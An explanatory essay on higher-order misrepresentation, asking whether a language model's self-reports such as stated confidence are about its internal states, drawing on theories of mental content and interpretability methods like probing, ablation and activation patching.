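# Higher-order misrepresentation as a test of whether a signal is about an internal state

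## What does it mean for one internal state to be about another?

Higher-order misrepresentation occurs when one state of a mind or machine wrongly describes another state of the same system. The idea comes from the philosophy of mind, where several theories of introspection and consciousness rely on states that describe other states. It has recently come to matter in practice too, because large language models, the systems behind chatbots, readily produce descriptions of themselves. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia and then for its confidence may reply "Canberra" and "95 per cent". The second reply looks like a report on a state inside the model. One proposed way to check is to ask whether the reply could misdescribe that state. Another is to remove or alter the state and see whether the reply changes accordingly.

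In the example, whatever inside the model yields "Canberra" is a first-order state, an internal state that concerns the task or the world. The confidence is a higher-order signal, an internal state or report that is a candidate for being about a first-order state but may turn out not to be. The term "internal state" is also neutral about whether the state represents anything. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, uses it this way, for any measured state of a system. The review keeps "representation" for a state that has content or stands in for something, which may be in the environment, be another internal state, or not exist at all, as with an imagined unicorn.

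### The gauge and the clock

The content, or aboutness, of a state is what it represents. Content fixes an accuracy condition, the way things must be for the state to be correct. Suppose a car's fuel gauge is stuck at half and the tank is empty. The gauge is wrong about the tank, because its reading is correct only if the tank is half full. If the dashboard clock is an hour slow, it is wrong about the time, but no reading on it could be wrong about the tank, because its accuracy condition does not involve fuel.

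Yet neither instrument responds to the fuel level. Whether the tank is filled or drained, the needle stays at half and the clock keeps running. Someone who knew nothing about dashboards and recorded only the two readings and the fuel level could not tell from those records which instrument was misrepresenting the fuel level.

A common explanation of why a stuck needle is still about the tank, even with the link between them broken, appeals to the needle's function. Feser (2010), explaining the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, gives the example of a doorbell. People take even a malfunctioning bell's ring to mean that someone has pushed the button, because indicating this is the bell's function. That function comes from the people who use doorbells, but Dretske suggests that natural functions can determine what mental states are about in the same way. As *Dretske on naturalizing the mind*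 summarises the view, a state that is supposed to indicate that it is dark has "it's dark" as its content, and it would keep that content even if something triggered it at noon. The inner signals of a language model are produced by training, so there is no design specification that gives their functions. What they are for, if anything, is part of what researchers want to find out.

It is tempting to skip the talk of functions and look for correlations. In the usual technical sense a state carries information about something when the two are statistically dependent, and that is easy to measure. But it leaves no room for error. Baker and colleagues imagine a person in prism glasses that flip the incoming image, who reaches left for an object on the right. It is natural to explain the mistake by saying that the visual system misrepresents where things are. The person's visual states, however,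 depend on the scene just as tightly as anyone else's, so a measure of information finds nothing amiss. (The same permissiveness gives rise to the disjunction problem, the problem of saying why a state that both faces and face-like electric outlets set off means "face" and is sometimes wrong, and does not simply mean "face or outlet".)

Correlation does no better at settling whether a state is about the world or about another state. Sebastián and Artiga, in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, work through a case from vision. The brain handles colour and motion along largely separate pathways and then combines the results, so that a red ball in flight produces a state for red, a state for movement, and from these a combined state for a red moving thing. The ball acts on the combined state only through the two earlier ones. The combined state will therefore usually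 go along with them at least as well as it goes along with the ball:

P(combined state | red state and movement state) ≥ P(combined state | red moving object)

When someone sees a ball, the visual system combines earlier brain states into a final state that is about the ball. A theory on which a state represents whatever best predicts it would wrongly imply that this final state is about the earlier brain states, since they predict it best. A state can be caused by a representation, even very reliably, without being about that representation.

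A metarepresentation is a representation whose content concerns another representation. Shea (2014), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, holds that a state qualifies if its correctness condition concerns the other representation's content, and that merely concerning the other representation is not enough. For example, the remark that a price tag was printed on a dot-matrix printer is about the tag but not its content, while the remark that the price has gone up since last week is about its content. Shea's own case is a signal in midbrain dopamine neurons, which fire more when an unexpected reward arrives and less when an expected one fails to come. On Shea's reading, the signal's content is that the reward the animal expected differs from what it is now getting, and by how much. If so, a rather simple signal in a rather simple circuit is about another state's content,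 without words or concepts.

### What happens inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each one. These lists pass through a series of layers. Each layer computes something from the current list at a position and adds the result back to that list, and this running total is called the residual stream. A layer can also bring in information from earlier positions in the text through a mechanism called attention. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model used in several of the experiments on confidence, has about sixty layers.

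After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to select the next token. A token's probability therefore measures how strongly the model favours that continuation, and the network computes it whether or not anyone asks how sure the model is. Researchers often use this probability as a stand-in for confidence, which is reasonable for many purposes, but a high probability on "Canberra" is primarily a fact about which word comes next.

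Every transformer layer after the first takes internal states as input. If that were enough to make a layer's output about those states, a transformer would be describing itself from the second layer onwards, whatever the task. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes this point with sentiment analysis. A model that labels a film review "positive" reads the label off its own hidden states, but nobody concludes that it is examining its representations of sentiment, because the label is about the review. The paper borrows a comparison from programming, where an ordinary program uses the values in memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. Transformers clearly use their internal values, but it is an open question whether they also obtain and act on descriptions of them.

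Even a correct self-description would not settle whether one internal state is about another. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of an activation vector passes a threshold. Since tampering often enlarges the vector, the rule could detect tampering well. But it might still be only a trigger, like a bimetallic strip that bends with the temperature without the device using it as a stand-in for temperature. They do not offer a criterion for deciding such cases, and they report disagreement in the literature about what makes one state a representation of another.

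### How researchers read and change a state

Verbal confidence is the confidence a model states in words or numbers when asked. Researchers have studied it more closely than any other higher-order signal, partly because they can measure it without access to the inside of the model, which the other tools require.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a probe that classifies a translation system's input as English or French from the first hidden layer. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, could read the model's eventual confidence rating from positions in the text where changing the activations did not affect the rating.

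Ablation removes an internal component or the information it carries, for example by replacing an activation with an average. Kumaran and colleagues averaged over fifty high-confidence and fifty low-confidence trials so that the replacement favored neither high nor low confidence. Steering adds a vector to the activations to implant or strengthen a state. When the vector encodes a concept, such as "sushi" or "justice", researchers also call this concept injection. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run. When Kumaran and colleagues moved an activation from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence dropped, although the text of the question and answer had not changed.

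Yetman describes how researchers combined these methods to study a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe could read from the network's activations whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they added a vector that flipped one square from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions for the next move changed to fit the altered board. This is good evidence that the network has a first-order state that represents the board, but it gives no reason to think that anything in the network represents that state in turn. To test for a higher-order signal, the experimenter has to check whether the signal changes when the first-order state does, and sometimes it doesn't.

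### Three explanations of a mismatch

A mismatch is any case in which the signal is inconsistent with the first-order state, whatever the cause. For example, researchers might ablate the state that makes a model answer "Canberra", after which the model names a different city on every attempt but still reports 95 per cent confidence.

If a model reports the same confidence after an internal state is ablated, the report may be about that state and now false, like a fuel gauge that reads half when the tank is empty. Or it may never have been about the state. The figure could depend on how familiar the question sounds, or on how often people give a number like 95 when asked how sure they are. Ablating the state would then leave the report unchanged for the same reason that draining the tank doesn't affect the car's clock. The report would still mislead anyone who relied on it, but it would not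 misdescribe the ablated state, because it doesn't describe that state.

The remaining possibility is that the experiment did not produce the situation it was meant to produce. The intervention may have removed too little. Yetman points out that neural networks are full of redundancy, so a behaviour can survive the loss of one of its causes because another is sufficient. The experimenter then believes the internal state is absent when some of it remains. Alternatively, the intervention may have done too much. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many common methods push activations outside the range they occupy when the network runs normally. This can be harmless, but it can also activate hidden pathways that play no part in ordinary operation. In constructed examples, the resulting behaviour seemed to confirm the hypothesis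 under test.

Researchers disagree about how often this spoils real experiments. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts one exchange, in which Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can succeed through a dormant parallel pathway and Wu and colleagues questioned how common that is in practice. Experimenters can at least check for the risk. Kumaran and colleagues compared the shifts their interventions caused with the ordinary variation between trials and found that the shifts stayed within that range.

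A broken device can still give a false signal. A stuck gauge, for example, can misrepresent the level in a tank because its makers decided what it was for before it jammed. No one has decided what a language model's internal signals are for. If an intervention cuts the link between a state and a signal, we would expect the signal to stop tracking the state, so the experiment doesn't show whether the signal was about the state beforehand.

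Philosophers who work on language models disagree about whether aboutness requires that error be possible. In a 2023 proposal that Yetman discusses, Harding counts a state as a representation only if it could, at least in principle, misrepresent. Yetman leaves this condition out. Harding includes it because correct representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. Yetman thinks the connection is too loose for that, since a driver who never leaves the highways can get around perfectly well with a map of Toronto that has the highways right and everything else wrong.

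Answering yes to the first question does not settle whether an actual mismatch is evidence of aboutness. The clock's failure to follow the fuel level, however long it continues, is no sign that the clock is about fuel. Nor is a mismatch necessary, since a gauge that has always read correctly is still about the tank.

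## Why is aboutness tied to the possibility of error?

The case of the prism glasses counts against the simplest theory of aboutness, which is that a state represents whatever it carries information about. The definition of information explains why.

### Information leaves no room for error

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a signal S and a state X it is

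I(S; X) = Σ p(s, x) log₂ [ p(s, x) / (p(s) p(x)) ]

where the sum runs over every pair of values. It is zero if the two are independent and rises as they become more dependent.

Suppose a model has stored the answers to exactly half of a set of questions, and has an internal signal that is on for 90 per cent of the questions whose answers it has stored and off for 90 per cent of the rest. The mutual information between the signal and whether the model has the answer is about 0.53 bits. If the signal is reversed, so that it is mostly off when the model has the answer and mostly on when it doesn't, the mutual information is still about 0.53 bits. But someone who took "on" to mean that the model has the answer, and "off" to mean that it doesn't, would be right 90 per cent of the time with the first signal and only 10 per cent of the time with the second. The mutual information is the same for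 both because it depends only on probabilities, not on what "on" means.

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, points out that such averages do not tell us what a particular signal conveys, and offers a definition for the single case. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is some petrol left only if its reading makes this certain. Dretske sets the threshold at 1 partly because anything lower would let information leak away along a chain of copies, even if each copy met the threshold. It follows that there is no false information, any more than a decoy duck is a kind of duck.

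This definition suits a theory of knowledge, which was part of Dretske's purpose, but it cannot fully explain aboutness. A gauge that reads half when the tank is empty does not carry the information that the tank is half full, so under the definition its reading has no false content. Bickhard states the general dilemma in *Interaction and Representation*. If a correspondence is what makes something a representation, the representation is correct when the correspondence holds and does not exist when it fails, so it can never be incorrect.

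### The horse, the cow and the famous name

A natural response is to require reliability instead of certainty. *Covariance II* sets out a theory of this kind, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory. It holds that a type of mental symbol expresses whatever property reliably causes it. Suppose someone looks out of the window at night, sees a cow, and thinks "horse", apparently by mistake. If cows on dark nights also reliably cause the "horse" symbol, then on this theory the symbol means "horse or cow on a dark night", and the thought is true. The disjunction problem is that any other apparently mistaken thought can be made true in the same way, by adding its cause to the symbol's meaning.

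Counting only what causes the symbol in good light doesn't help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that Fodor asked why the symbol should keep the meaning "horse" in bad light, since it might mean "horse" by day and "horse or cow" by night.

The problem carries over to higher-order signals. Suppose a language model has an internal signal that leads it to answer when on and to reply that it doesn't know when off. Usually the signal is on when the model has stored a relevant fact. A user then asks about someone famous whose name appeared in thousands of photo captions in the training data. The name is thoroughly familiar, but the model has not stored a single fact about the person. The signal comes on and the model invents a biography. (Researchers have measured "known entity" features in real models, but the argument needs only the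 imagined case.)

We could say that the signal means "I know this" and is wrong, or that it means "this is familiar" and is right, and the error occurs when the rest of the network treats familiarity as knowledge. On the second description, the signal isn't about the model's store of facts. We can't decide between the two descriptions by observing more instances of the signal firing, since both fit the same pattern of firing.

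### What could make the signal wrong?

Dretske's own answer is that a structure's content is the information it came to carry during learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, correcting mistakes, until a structure in the child's head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has set off a structure that developed to carry information about birds, and the child has a false belief. To identify that information, Dretske looks at what the learner is sensitive to. All water contains oxygen atoms, but a child who has learned "water" does not apply the word to rust, which also contains oxygen, so the child's concept is not of oxygen.

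Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. He also asked why we shouldn't say that the child learned "bird or aeroplane", since an aeroplane seen just before the lessons finished would have set off the same structure. The theory can't answer that the teacher meant to teach "bird", because the teacher's intentions would then supply the content, and the theory was meant to explain content without assuming any.

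Whether the signal is in error about the famous name therefore depends largely on its training. If training included familiar names with no facts behind them, and corrected the signal when it came on for them, there is a good case that the signal came to carry information about stored facts and that coming on for such a name later is an error. If training never included such names, Fodor's question has no good answer. Dretske's test for oxygen also supports reading the signal as "this is familiar" if familiarity is what the signal responds to.

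In later work Dretske relied more on functions. As Stich summarises the idea, an internal state C indicates some condition F, and conditioning then links C to a movement because C indicates F. From then on, C has the function of indicating F. In the model's case, training linked the signal to answering because the signal indicated stored facts, so indicating them is its function. This account therefore seems to count the signal as wrong.

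But if indication requires a lawful guarantee, a signal that familiarity alone can set off never indicated stored facts. If the guarantee did hold, and still holds, the signal cannot be wrong now. Slater argues similarly in *Naturalizing Semantics* that learning, combined with natural meaning that does not change over time, does not make misrepresentation possible under the laws of nature. Dretske has a possible reply, because he assesses information against background conditions that he treats as fixed. Perhaps every familiar name in training came with facts, and the guarantee held only there. But then Fodor's question about the last afternoon applies again.

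Fodor's own theory does without a history. The idea is that mistakes are parasitic on correct uses. Cows set off "horse" only because horses do, whereas horses would set it off even if cows never did. In the form the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a symbol "X" means X if:

1. it is a law that Xs cause "X"s;
2. if anything other than an X causes "X"s, its doing so depends on Xs causing "X"s, and the reverse dependence does not hold;
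3. the dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

On Fodor's theory, whether the signal is wrong about the famous name depends on how it is wired. Suppose that stored facts affect the signal only by making a name register as familiar. Cutting the link from familiarity to the signal would then also remove the influence of stored facts, but familiar names would still turn the signal on if the link from stored facts to familiarity were cut. The signal's response to stored facts therefore depends on its response to familiarity, which is the reverse of what "I know this" requires, so the signal means "this is familiar" and is correct. If the signal instead responds to retrieval, and a famous name sets it off only because the name's effects resemble a retrieval, the dependence may run in the direction Fodor needs, and the signal is wrong. An experimenter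 could investigate this by cutting links one at a time.

The theory has well-known difficulties. The philosophers Adams and Aizawa noted that a microelectrode could trigger almost any brain event, whether or not horses also trigger it, which violates the second condition. Steering can likewise turn on the signal in a language model regardless of names or facts, so few of a network's internal states would meet the condition as written. Bickhard argues that the conditions are also too easy to meet. A poison molecule that mimics a transmitter can trigger a cell only because the transmitter can, and the dependence is asymmetric, yet nothing in the cell represents anything.

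Teleosemantics, a third family of theories that includes Ruth Millikan's and Karen Neander's, explains content through functions fixed by natural selection. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why ancestors with hearts survived. Pumping is therefore its function, and a heart that stops fails to perform it. Similarly, some neurons in a rabbit might fire both at dogs and at things that merely look like dogs. Millikan and Neander answer the disjunction problem by arguing that these neurons represent dogs, because the rabbits did well by avoiding dogs, which eat rabbits, and not by avoiding harmless look-alikes.

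They disagree about which part of the explanation fixes the content. Millikan looks to the consumer, the mechanism or animal that acts on a state. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates this with vervet monkeys, which run into trees at one alarm call and look up at another. Each call is true in the circumstances where the listeners' response helps them survive. Neander pays closer attention to what the state responds to. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, reports Neander's analysis of the toad, whose prey-catching cells fire at anything small and wormlike that moves, edible or not, and ignore food that does not look like that. Neander concludes that the cells represent a moving wormlike stimulus, whereas Millikan holds that the similar state in a frog represents frog food.

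So if a toad snaps at a moving strip of cardboard, its state is wrong on a Millikan-style account and right on Neander's, although the toad gets no food either way. The two theories are built on the same notion of function, but if we let training stand in for natural selection, they also disagree about the famous name, which is the case that matters here. The consumer is the part of the network that answers, and answering succeeds only if the fact is there, so for Millikan the signal means "I know this" and is false. Neander's approach favours "this is familiar", which is true.

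Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, widens the range of functions. A system's task functions are outputs that it produces robustly, from a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. In each case, either someone designed the system to produce the output, or natural selection, learning from feedback or a contribution to the organism's survival has stabilised it. A state represents the thing whose correlation with it explains the system's success without help from a further correlation. The frog's cells represent nutritious flying objects because their correlation with those objects directly explains how the frog gets fed. Their correlation with little black things explains this only if we add that little black things tend to be nutritious. Similarly, familiarity explains the model's correct answers only because familiar names usually come with stored facts. The signal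 therefore means "I know this", and it is wrong when a name is familiar but the model has no stored facts about it.

Egan objects that the correlations with flies, with dark moving things and with food are equally objective, but we favour the last because it gives a simpler explanation, and our preferences should not determine what a state means. Shea holds that causal explanations rest on dependence relations that are objective, whoever is asking. Egan accepts that the relations are objective but denies that they determine a single content, and treats content as a convenient gloss on the underlying facts. If Egan is right, once we know what turns the signal on and what it does, there may be no further fact about whether it is false.

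Philosophers have not settled this question. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a philosophy blog post, describes three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University who took it as accepted wisdom that nobody had solved the disjunction problem. This surprised the writer, who thought the theories had made important progress.

### In what sense must error be possible?

These accounts all try to allow for error, but they do not require that any error has occurred. Shea treats the capacity to misrepresent as a test that any good theory of content must pass, and Harding makes it a criterion, both because misrepresentation explains failure. For example, a man misses his train because he wrongly thinks it is not yet eight o'clock. In Egan's *How to think about mental content*, the possibility of misrepresentation separates a robust notion of representation from "merely representing".

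"Possible" needs some care. It is logically possible that the spring in a voltmeter will start to behave like putty, but possibilities that remote tell us little about the instrument. A more useful question holds the content of a state fixed and asks whether the laws of nature allow that state to occur when its accuracy condition is not met. For that to make sense, something other than the present facts must fix the content, such as a history of learning or a function. A fuel gauge that has never been wrong passes, because its needle could jam, while the dashboard clock still fails as a representation of fuel. (A thought such as "I am now thinking" seems to be about something although it can't be false, and is an obvious challenge to the requirement.)

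Error could also be constant. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, points out that there may be no colours in the world, in which case colour experience is wrong in the same way every time. Theories like Dretske's, Fodor's and Millikan's have trouble explaining this, because they rely on a connection between a state and the thing it represents, and there would be no colours for the experience to be connected to. The higher-order equivalent would be a signal that attributes to a first-order state a property that no such state ever has.

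A system that can make errors can't necessarily get every case right. *More about Error* calls an error forced if nothing in the system's scheme of representation fits the target. For example, if our imagined signal is meant to represent how well the model remembers something but can only be on or off, it will be inaccurate about a half-remembered fact.

The same chapter distinguishes accuracy from effectiveness. A field mouse may be better off with a quick detector that mistakes many crows for hawks than with a slower one that makes fewer mistakes, provided the quick one never misses a hawk. The quick detector's false alarms are still errors, even if the mouse is better off with it. This is a problem for any theory that defines correctness by usefulness, and it becomes pressing with neural networks, because training rewards whatever improves performance.

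### Must the system be able to detect its own errors?

Bickhard thinks the possibility of error is too weak a requirement. He thinks a representation must be able to be wrong in a way the system itself can detect. Otherwise the error exists only for an observer who can see both the representation and the world. Evolutionary history may determine what a frog's state is about, but the frog knows nothing of that history and cannot compare it with the pebble in front of it. A system also cannot check which of its causal connections depend on which others. Bickhard adds that a system cannot learn from errors it cannot detect.

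The proposed alternative starts from action. A system marks which interactions are available and which internal state each should lead to. If it tries one and ends up in a different state, the marking presupposed something false about the environment. No one needs to compare a representation with the world from outside, because arriving in the wrong state is a fact within the system that can influence what it does next.

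In the famous-name case, suppose the signal prepares the network for a successful retrieval, but the retrieval comes back empty, and the network detects the discrepancy and withdraws its answer. That would meet Bickhard's requirement. If the network instead invents a biography, and nothing inside it ever differs from what a real retrieval would have produced, only outside observers can detect the error. Training is a harder case because a training program detects the network's errors and adjusts its weights, but the program is not obviously part of the system and usually stops running before the public uses the model.

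Bickhard may well be right about what makes something a representation for the system that has it, but it is less clear that aboutness in general requires a system to be able to detect its own errors. We readily say that a person has a false belief even if they will never be able to discover the error. However, a system that does detect the mismatch gives much better evidence that it treats the signal as something that can be right or wrong about its object.

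### Which training objective sets the standard?

Language models did not evolve, so a theory that relies only on evolutionary history hardly applies to them. Feser notes that the natural functions Dretske had in mind most plausibly derive from biological need, which a network does not have. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, suggest that Shea's theory fits better because it allows learning and design to determine functions. Training adjusts a network's weights because of their effects on its output, which looks like a fair case of stabilisation through feedback.

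A chatbot goes through more than one kind of training, though. In the first stage, pretraining, it learns to predict text. For each token its loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log₂ p(actual next token | preceding text)

Developers then train the model further, often by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The two stages can set different standards. If a document's author believes the earth is flat, a good predictor should predict that the author will say so.

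*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, discusses this difficulty ("interp" is short for interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks). One speaker, Steve, says that when a language model writes that the earth is flat, we can call this false, but only by our standards, as we might with an encyclopedia entry. Judged as a text predictor, the model seems to be doing a good job. The other speaker, John, considers a component inside the network. Training may have optimised an activation vector to fire exactly when horses are involved, but the vector may still sometimes fire for a cow at night. Researchers who look only at what activates the vector will then think it represents a strange mixture of things, when in fact it represents horses and is sometimes wrong.

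A model that predicts text well on average can still be wrong as a predictor in individual cases. Suppose the text about our famous person reaches "was born in". If the "I know this" signal leads the model to put most of its probability on an invented city and only 0.01 on the real one, the loss on that token is about 6.6 bits. If the model had instead spread its probability evenly over twenty cities, including the right one, the loss would have been about 4.3 bits. So even pure text prediction penalises false certainty, but it doesn't train the model to say "I don't know", because biographies seldom continue that way.

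Later training might or might not reward saying so. If the grading gives credit for correct answers and takes nothing off for wrong ones, answering is never worse than declining, and a signal that comes on too readily doesn't lower the score. Such a signal would resemble the mouse's quick hawk detector. Whether we call its false alarms errors depends on whether its function is to track stored facts or to maximise reward, and we may not be able to tell which from the training record alone.

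One commenter on the dialogue proposes ignoring history and counting an activation as mistaken if and only if it leads to bad predictions. Someone who thinks "horse" and confidently expects to see a horse when a torch comes on is mistaken if the torch reveals a cow. If they expect brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, the activation may just mean "horse or cow at night". The same test works for the famous name. A signal functions as "I know this" if it makes the model concentrate its probability on one city, and as "this is familiar" if it leaves the probability spread across cities.

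This test is attractive, especially because researchers could apply it to a network whose training history they do not know. But to use it, we must already know what counts as a prediction and what would make it correct. For a language model, the actual next token determines whether a prediction is correct, but the output counts as a prediction of that token largely because training scored it as one, so the test still depends on training history. The test also doesn't show which part of the system is at fault. Baker and colleagues use the term "misuse" for failures in which a state carries good information but the rest of the system handles it wrongly. A correct "this is familiar" signal that later layers treat as knowledge would produce the same bad prediction as a false "I know this" signal.

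Another commenter doubts that single components have functions of their own. A network could recognise objects well even if each component responded to an odd assortment of things, such as horses, night-time cows, submarines and the back legs of tarantulas, provided there were enough components, arranged in the right way. Training does adjust individual weights, but only according to their effect on the final output. Another possibility is that a feature that seems to confuse cats with raccoons is an artefact of the researchers' extraction method, and the network itself makes no such mistake.

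One comment suggests that a response is a malfunction if selection is going to work against it, which could cover responses to names that never came up in training. Inventing biographies would be a malfunction, for example, if developers later trained the model out of it. Shea rejects functions based on future selection. Almost any response might be reinforced or eliminated in some circumstances, and what happens later cannot explain why the system responds as it does now.

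More correlational data would not settle the matter either. Landau and Keren discuss the claim that large models are converging on a shared representation of reality, which rests on evidence that their activations group inputs in similar ways. They reply that this similarity cannot show what the activations represent or distinguish a correct state from an error. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who showed that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations and found that much of the apparent convergence disappeared once they controlled for this. Landau and Keren question whether it is coherent to assess content independently of any particular task.

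Naming a task supplies a standard, but we still have to decide which task to name. Baker and colleagues accept that there may be several legitimate answers, and point out that further training can give an existing representation a new role. For example, a signal that first helped a model predict how people write about famous names might later control whether the model answers questions about them. If its function changes, the same activity could correctly indicate familiarity before the change and falsely indicate knowledge after it.

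## Can a state about one's own mind be immune to error?

Some thoughts about one's own mind seem immune to error, even though the theories of content so far all allow a signal about one's own states to be wrong. In the 1980s the philosopher Tyler Burge drew attention to thoughts such as "I am now thinking that water is wet". To have this thought a person must think that water is wet, and that is all it takes for the thought to be true. Its truth doesn't depend on careful introspection, so it would be just as true in someone half asleep.

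If Burge's thought is about the person's own thinking, as it certainly seems to be, then one state can be about another without any possibility of error. A fuel gauge that has never misread could still jam tomorrow, but Burge's thought can't fail in a comparable way, because having it makes it true.

The guarantee, however, covers thinking only in the sense of having something in mind. A nervous passenger can think "I believe that flying is safe" and be mistaken, because one can have the idea in mind without believing it. One can also be mistaken about what one hopes or fears, and about what one was thinking a minute ago.

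Sydney Shoemaker defended a connection that does apply to beliefs. He imagines a "self-blind" person who is rational and has the concept of belief, but can discover their own beliefs only as they discover other people's, by watching what they do. When asked whether they believe it is raining, this person, being rational, would see that they can answer by considering whether it is raining. They would therefore speak and act like anyone with ordinary self-knowledge, and Shoemaker concludes that self-blindness of this kind is impossible. On this view, a belief partly constitutes the belief that one has it, rather than being a separate state that causes it.

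Shoemaker's account poses a weaker challenge than Burge's. It gives more support to the claim that rational people are aware of their beliefs than to the claim that they never think they have a belief they lack. It also depends on rationality, which comes in degrees. A self-deceived person may sincerely profess a belief that nothing else they do supports, so the account leaves at least some room for error.

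### Armstrong's argument and Wittgenstein's diary

David Armstrong argued in the 1960s that awareness of a mental state can always be mistaken. The argument relies on an idea from Hume, that no logical necessity connects two distinct things:

1. A mental state and the awareness of it are distinct states.
2. If two states are distinct, either could exist without the other.
3. Awareness that existed without its object would be mistaken.
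4. So it is always possible for such awareness to be mistaken.

Burge's example is an exception to the first premise. The thought that water is wet is part of the thought "I am now thinking that water is wet", and a whole cannot exist without its parts. Shoemaker's account conflicts with the premise for a similar reason. Armstrong's conclusion therefore holds only where the states are distinct.

Even there, the argument establishes only a logical possibility. It is more useful to ask whether the laws of nature allow a signal to occur without its object. They usually do when the signal and the object are separate physical components, because connections between components can fail. Activations in two different layers of a neural network are separate in this way, since an experimenter can overwrite one and leave the other alone.

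Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* suggests a more radical objection. Wittgenstein imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain sensation occurs, and whose only check on whether today's sensation is the same as last week's is that it seems so. In that case "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and Wittgenstein concludes that we can't talk about "right" here at all. If the same applied to Burge's thought, the thought would have no accuracy condition, so it would be neither infallible nor about anything.

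But for the diarist, only the impression of being right determines what being right would be. Burge's thought has an accuracy condition that anyone can state, and most people fail to meet it at most moments because they are not thinking about water. The thought is true because the person meets the condition, whether or not it seems true to them. So Burge's thought has a standard of correctness that the diarist lacks, even though the thought always meets it.

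### Must each state be able to err, or only its kind?

We could keep the requirement by applying it to kinds of state, or to the capacity that produces them, rather than to each individual state. The concepts in Burge's thought also occur in "I was thinking about water at noon" and "She is thinking that water is wet", both of which can be false. If a creature could form the self-verifying thought but could not use any part of it in another thought, we would have little reason to say that its thought was about thinking, or even that it had parts.

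Beliefs in necessary truths and falsehoods also suggest that what a particular belief is about doesn't depend on whether that belief could have had a different truth value. The belief that 7 + 5 = 12 cannot be false, yet it is plainly about numbers, and the ability that produces it will sometimes give 13 instead. The belief that there is a largest prime number cannot be true, but it is also about numbers.

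Arithmetic differs from "I am now thinking that water is wet" in one respect, which makes it the harder case for anyone who hopes to explain content through accuracy conditions alone. "I am now thinking that water is wet" rules out many situations, so anyone who overhears it learns something about the speaker. But "7 + 5 = 12" is true however things are. If an accuracy condition is just the set of situations in which a belief is correct, this belief has the same accuracy condition as every other necessary truth. To explain why it is about seven and five in particular, we have to look at its parts and how they combine.

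Moving from single states to kinds also creates a difficulty, because we can define kinds as widely or narrowly as we like. A car's clock and its fuel gauge are both dashboard instruments, and dashboard instruments can be wrong about fuel, but that doesn't make the clock about fuel. Thoughts of the form "I am now thinking that such and such" make up a narrow kind whose members are never wrong. The most natural way to choose is to require that some representation that uses the same parts in the same roles could be false. Burge's thought and the sum then both qualify, and the clock does not.

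This does not help if the signal is a single activation that is either on or off, because it has no components for other representations to reuse. We still have to ask whether the mechanism behind it could turn it on when its supposed object is missing. The original requirement therefore applies to simple signals more or less unchanged.

### States that quote their targets

Burge's thought is immune to error because it contains the thought it is about. Several philosophers have tried to extend this arrangement to sensations, but they face a tension that Pacholik-Żuromska (2020) describes in *False Re-Representations in Self-Knowledge*. For self-knowledge to be immune to error, it seems that a state must be present to the subject with no representation in between, but for self-knowledge to be knowledge, it must have a content that the facts could satisfy.

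Quotation is the usual model for how a state about one's own mind could be immune to error. David Papineau once proposed that the concept we use to think about an experience includes the experience, much as a quotation includes the quoted words. Picciuto (2011), in *Addressing Higher-Order Misrepresentation with Quotational Thought*, turns this into a theory of consciousness. When someone sees a swan, a visual state first represents the swan unconsciously. A higher-order state with the structure THE STATE <...> then forms, and the visual state itself fills the gap. There is no second description of the visual state that could fail to match it. Picciuto concludes that higher-order misrepresentation is impossible in theory, not just rare, and still regards the result as a metarepresentation. The brain does not have to literally nest one state inside another, just as we could mark a quotation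 by underlining the words and tie it just as closely to what it quotes.

Coleman (2018), in *The merits of higher-order thought theories*, proposes a similar structure, roughly "This state is present: '...'", and illustrates it with an argument between two people, in which Florence shouts something. Someone who later reports what she shouted may paraphrase it wrongly. Playing a recording is safer. With a time machine, the speaker could return to the moment, begin "She said", and point to the utterance as it happened. The utterance would then present itself, so the speaker could not misreport it. Coleman infers that the higher-order state does not represent its target at all, because a state that is already there needs no representation.

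Coleman's and Picciuto's proposals are very similar but lead to opposite conclusions about aboutness. Coleman has classified the structure correctly if something can represent a state only when it could also misrepresent it. If Picciuto is right, that requirement does not hold for these states individually.

If a higher-order state contains the state it is about, it is guaranteed to pick out the right target, but that doesn't guarantee that whatever else it attributes to the target is correct. Quotation is similar. A pair of quotation marks can't be wrong about which words stand between them, but adding "she said" attributes those words to someone, and that can be false. Likewise, a mental frame that adds only "this is present" to the state it contains will always be correct, while one that adds "this is a headache" will be wrong if the state is an itch. A report of 95 per cent confidence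 attributes a degree of confidence, so the figure could be wrong even if the report somehow contained the state it was about.

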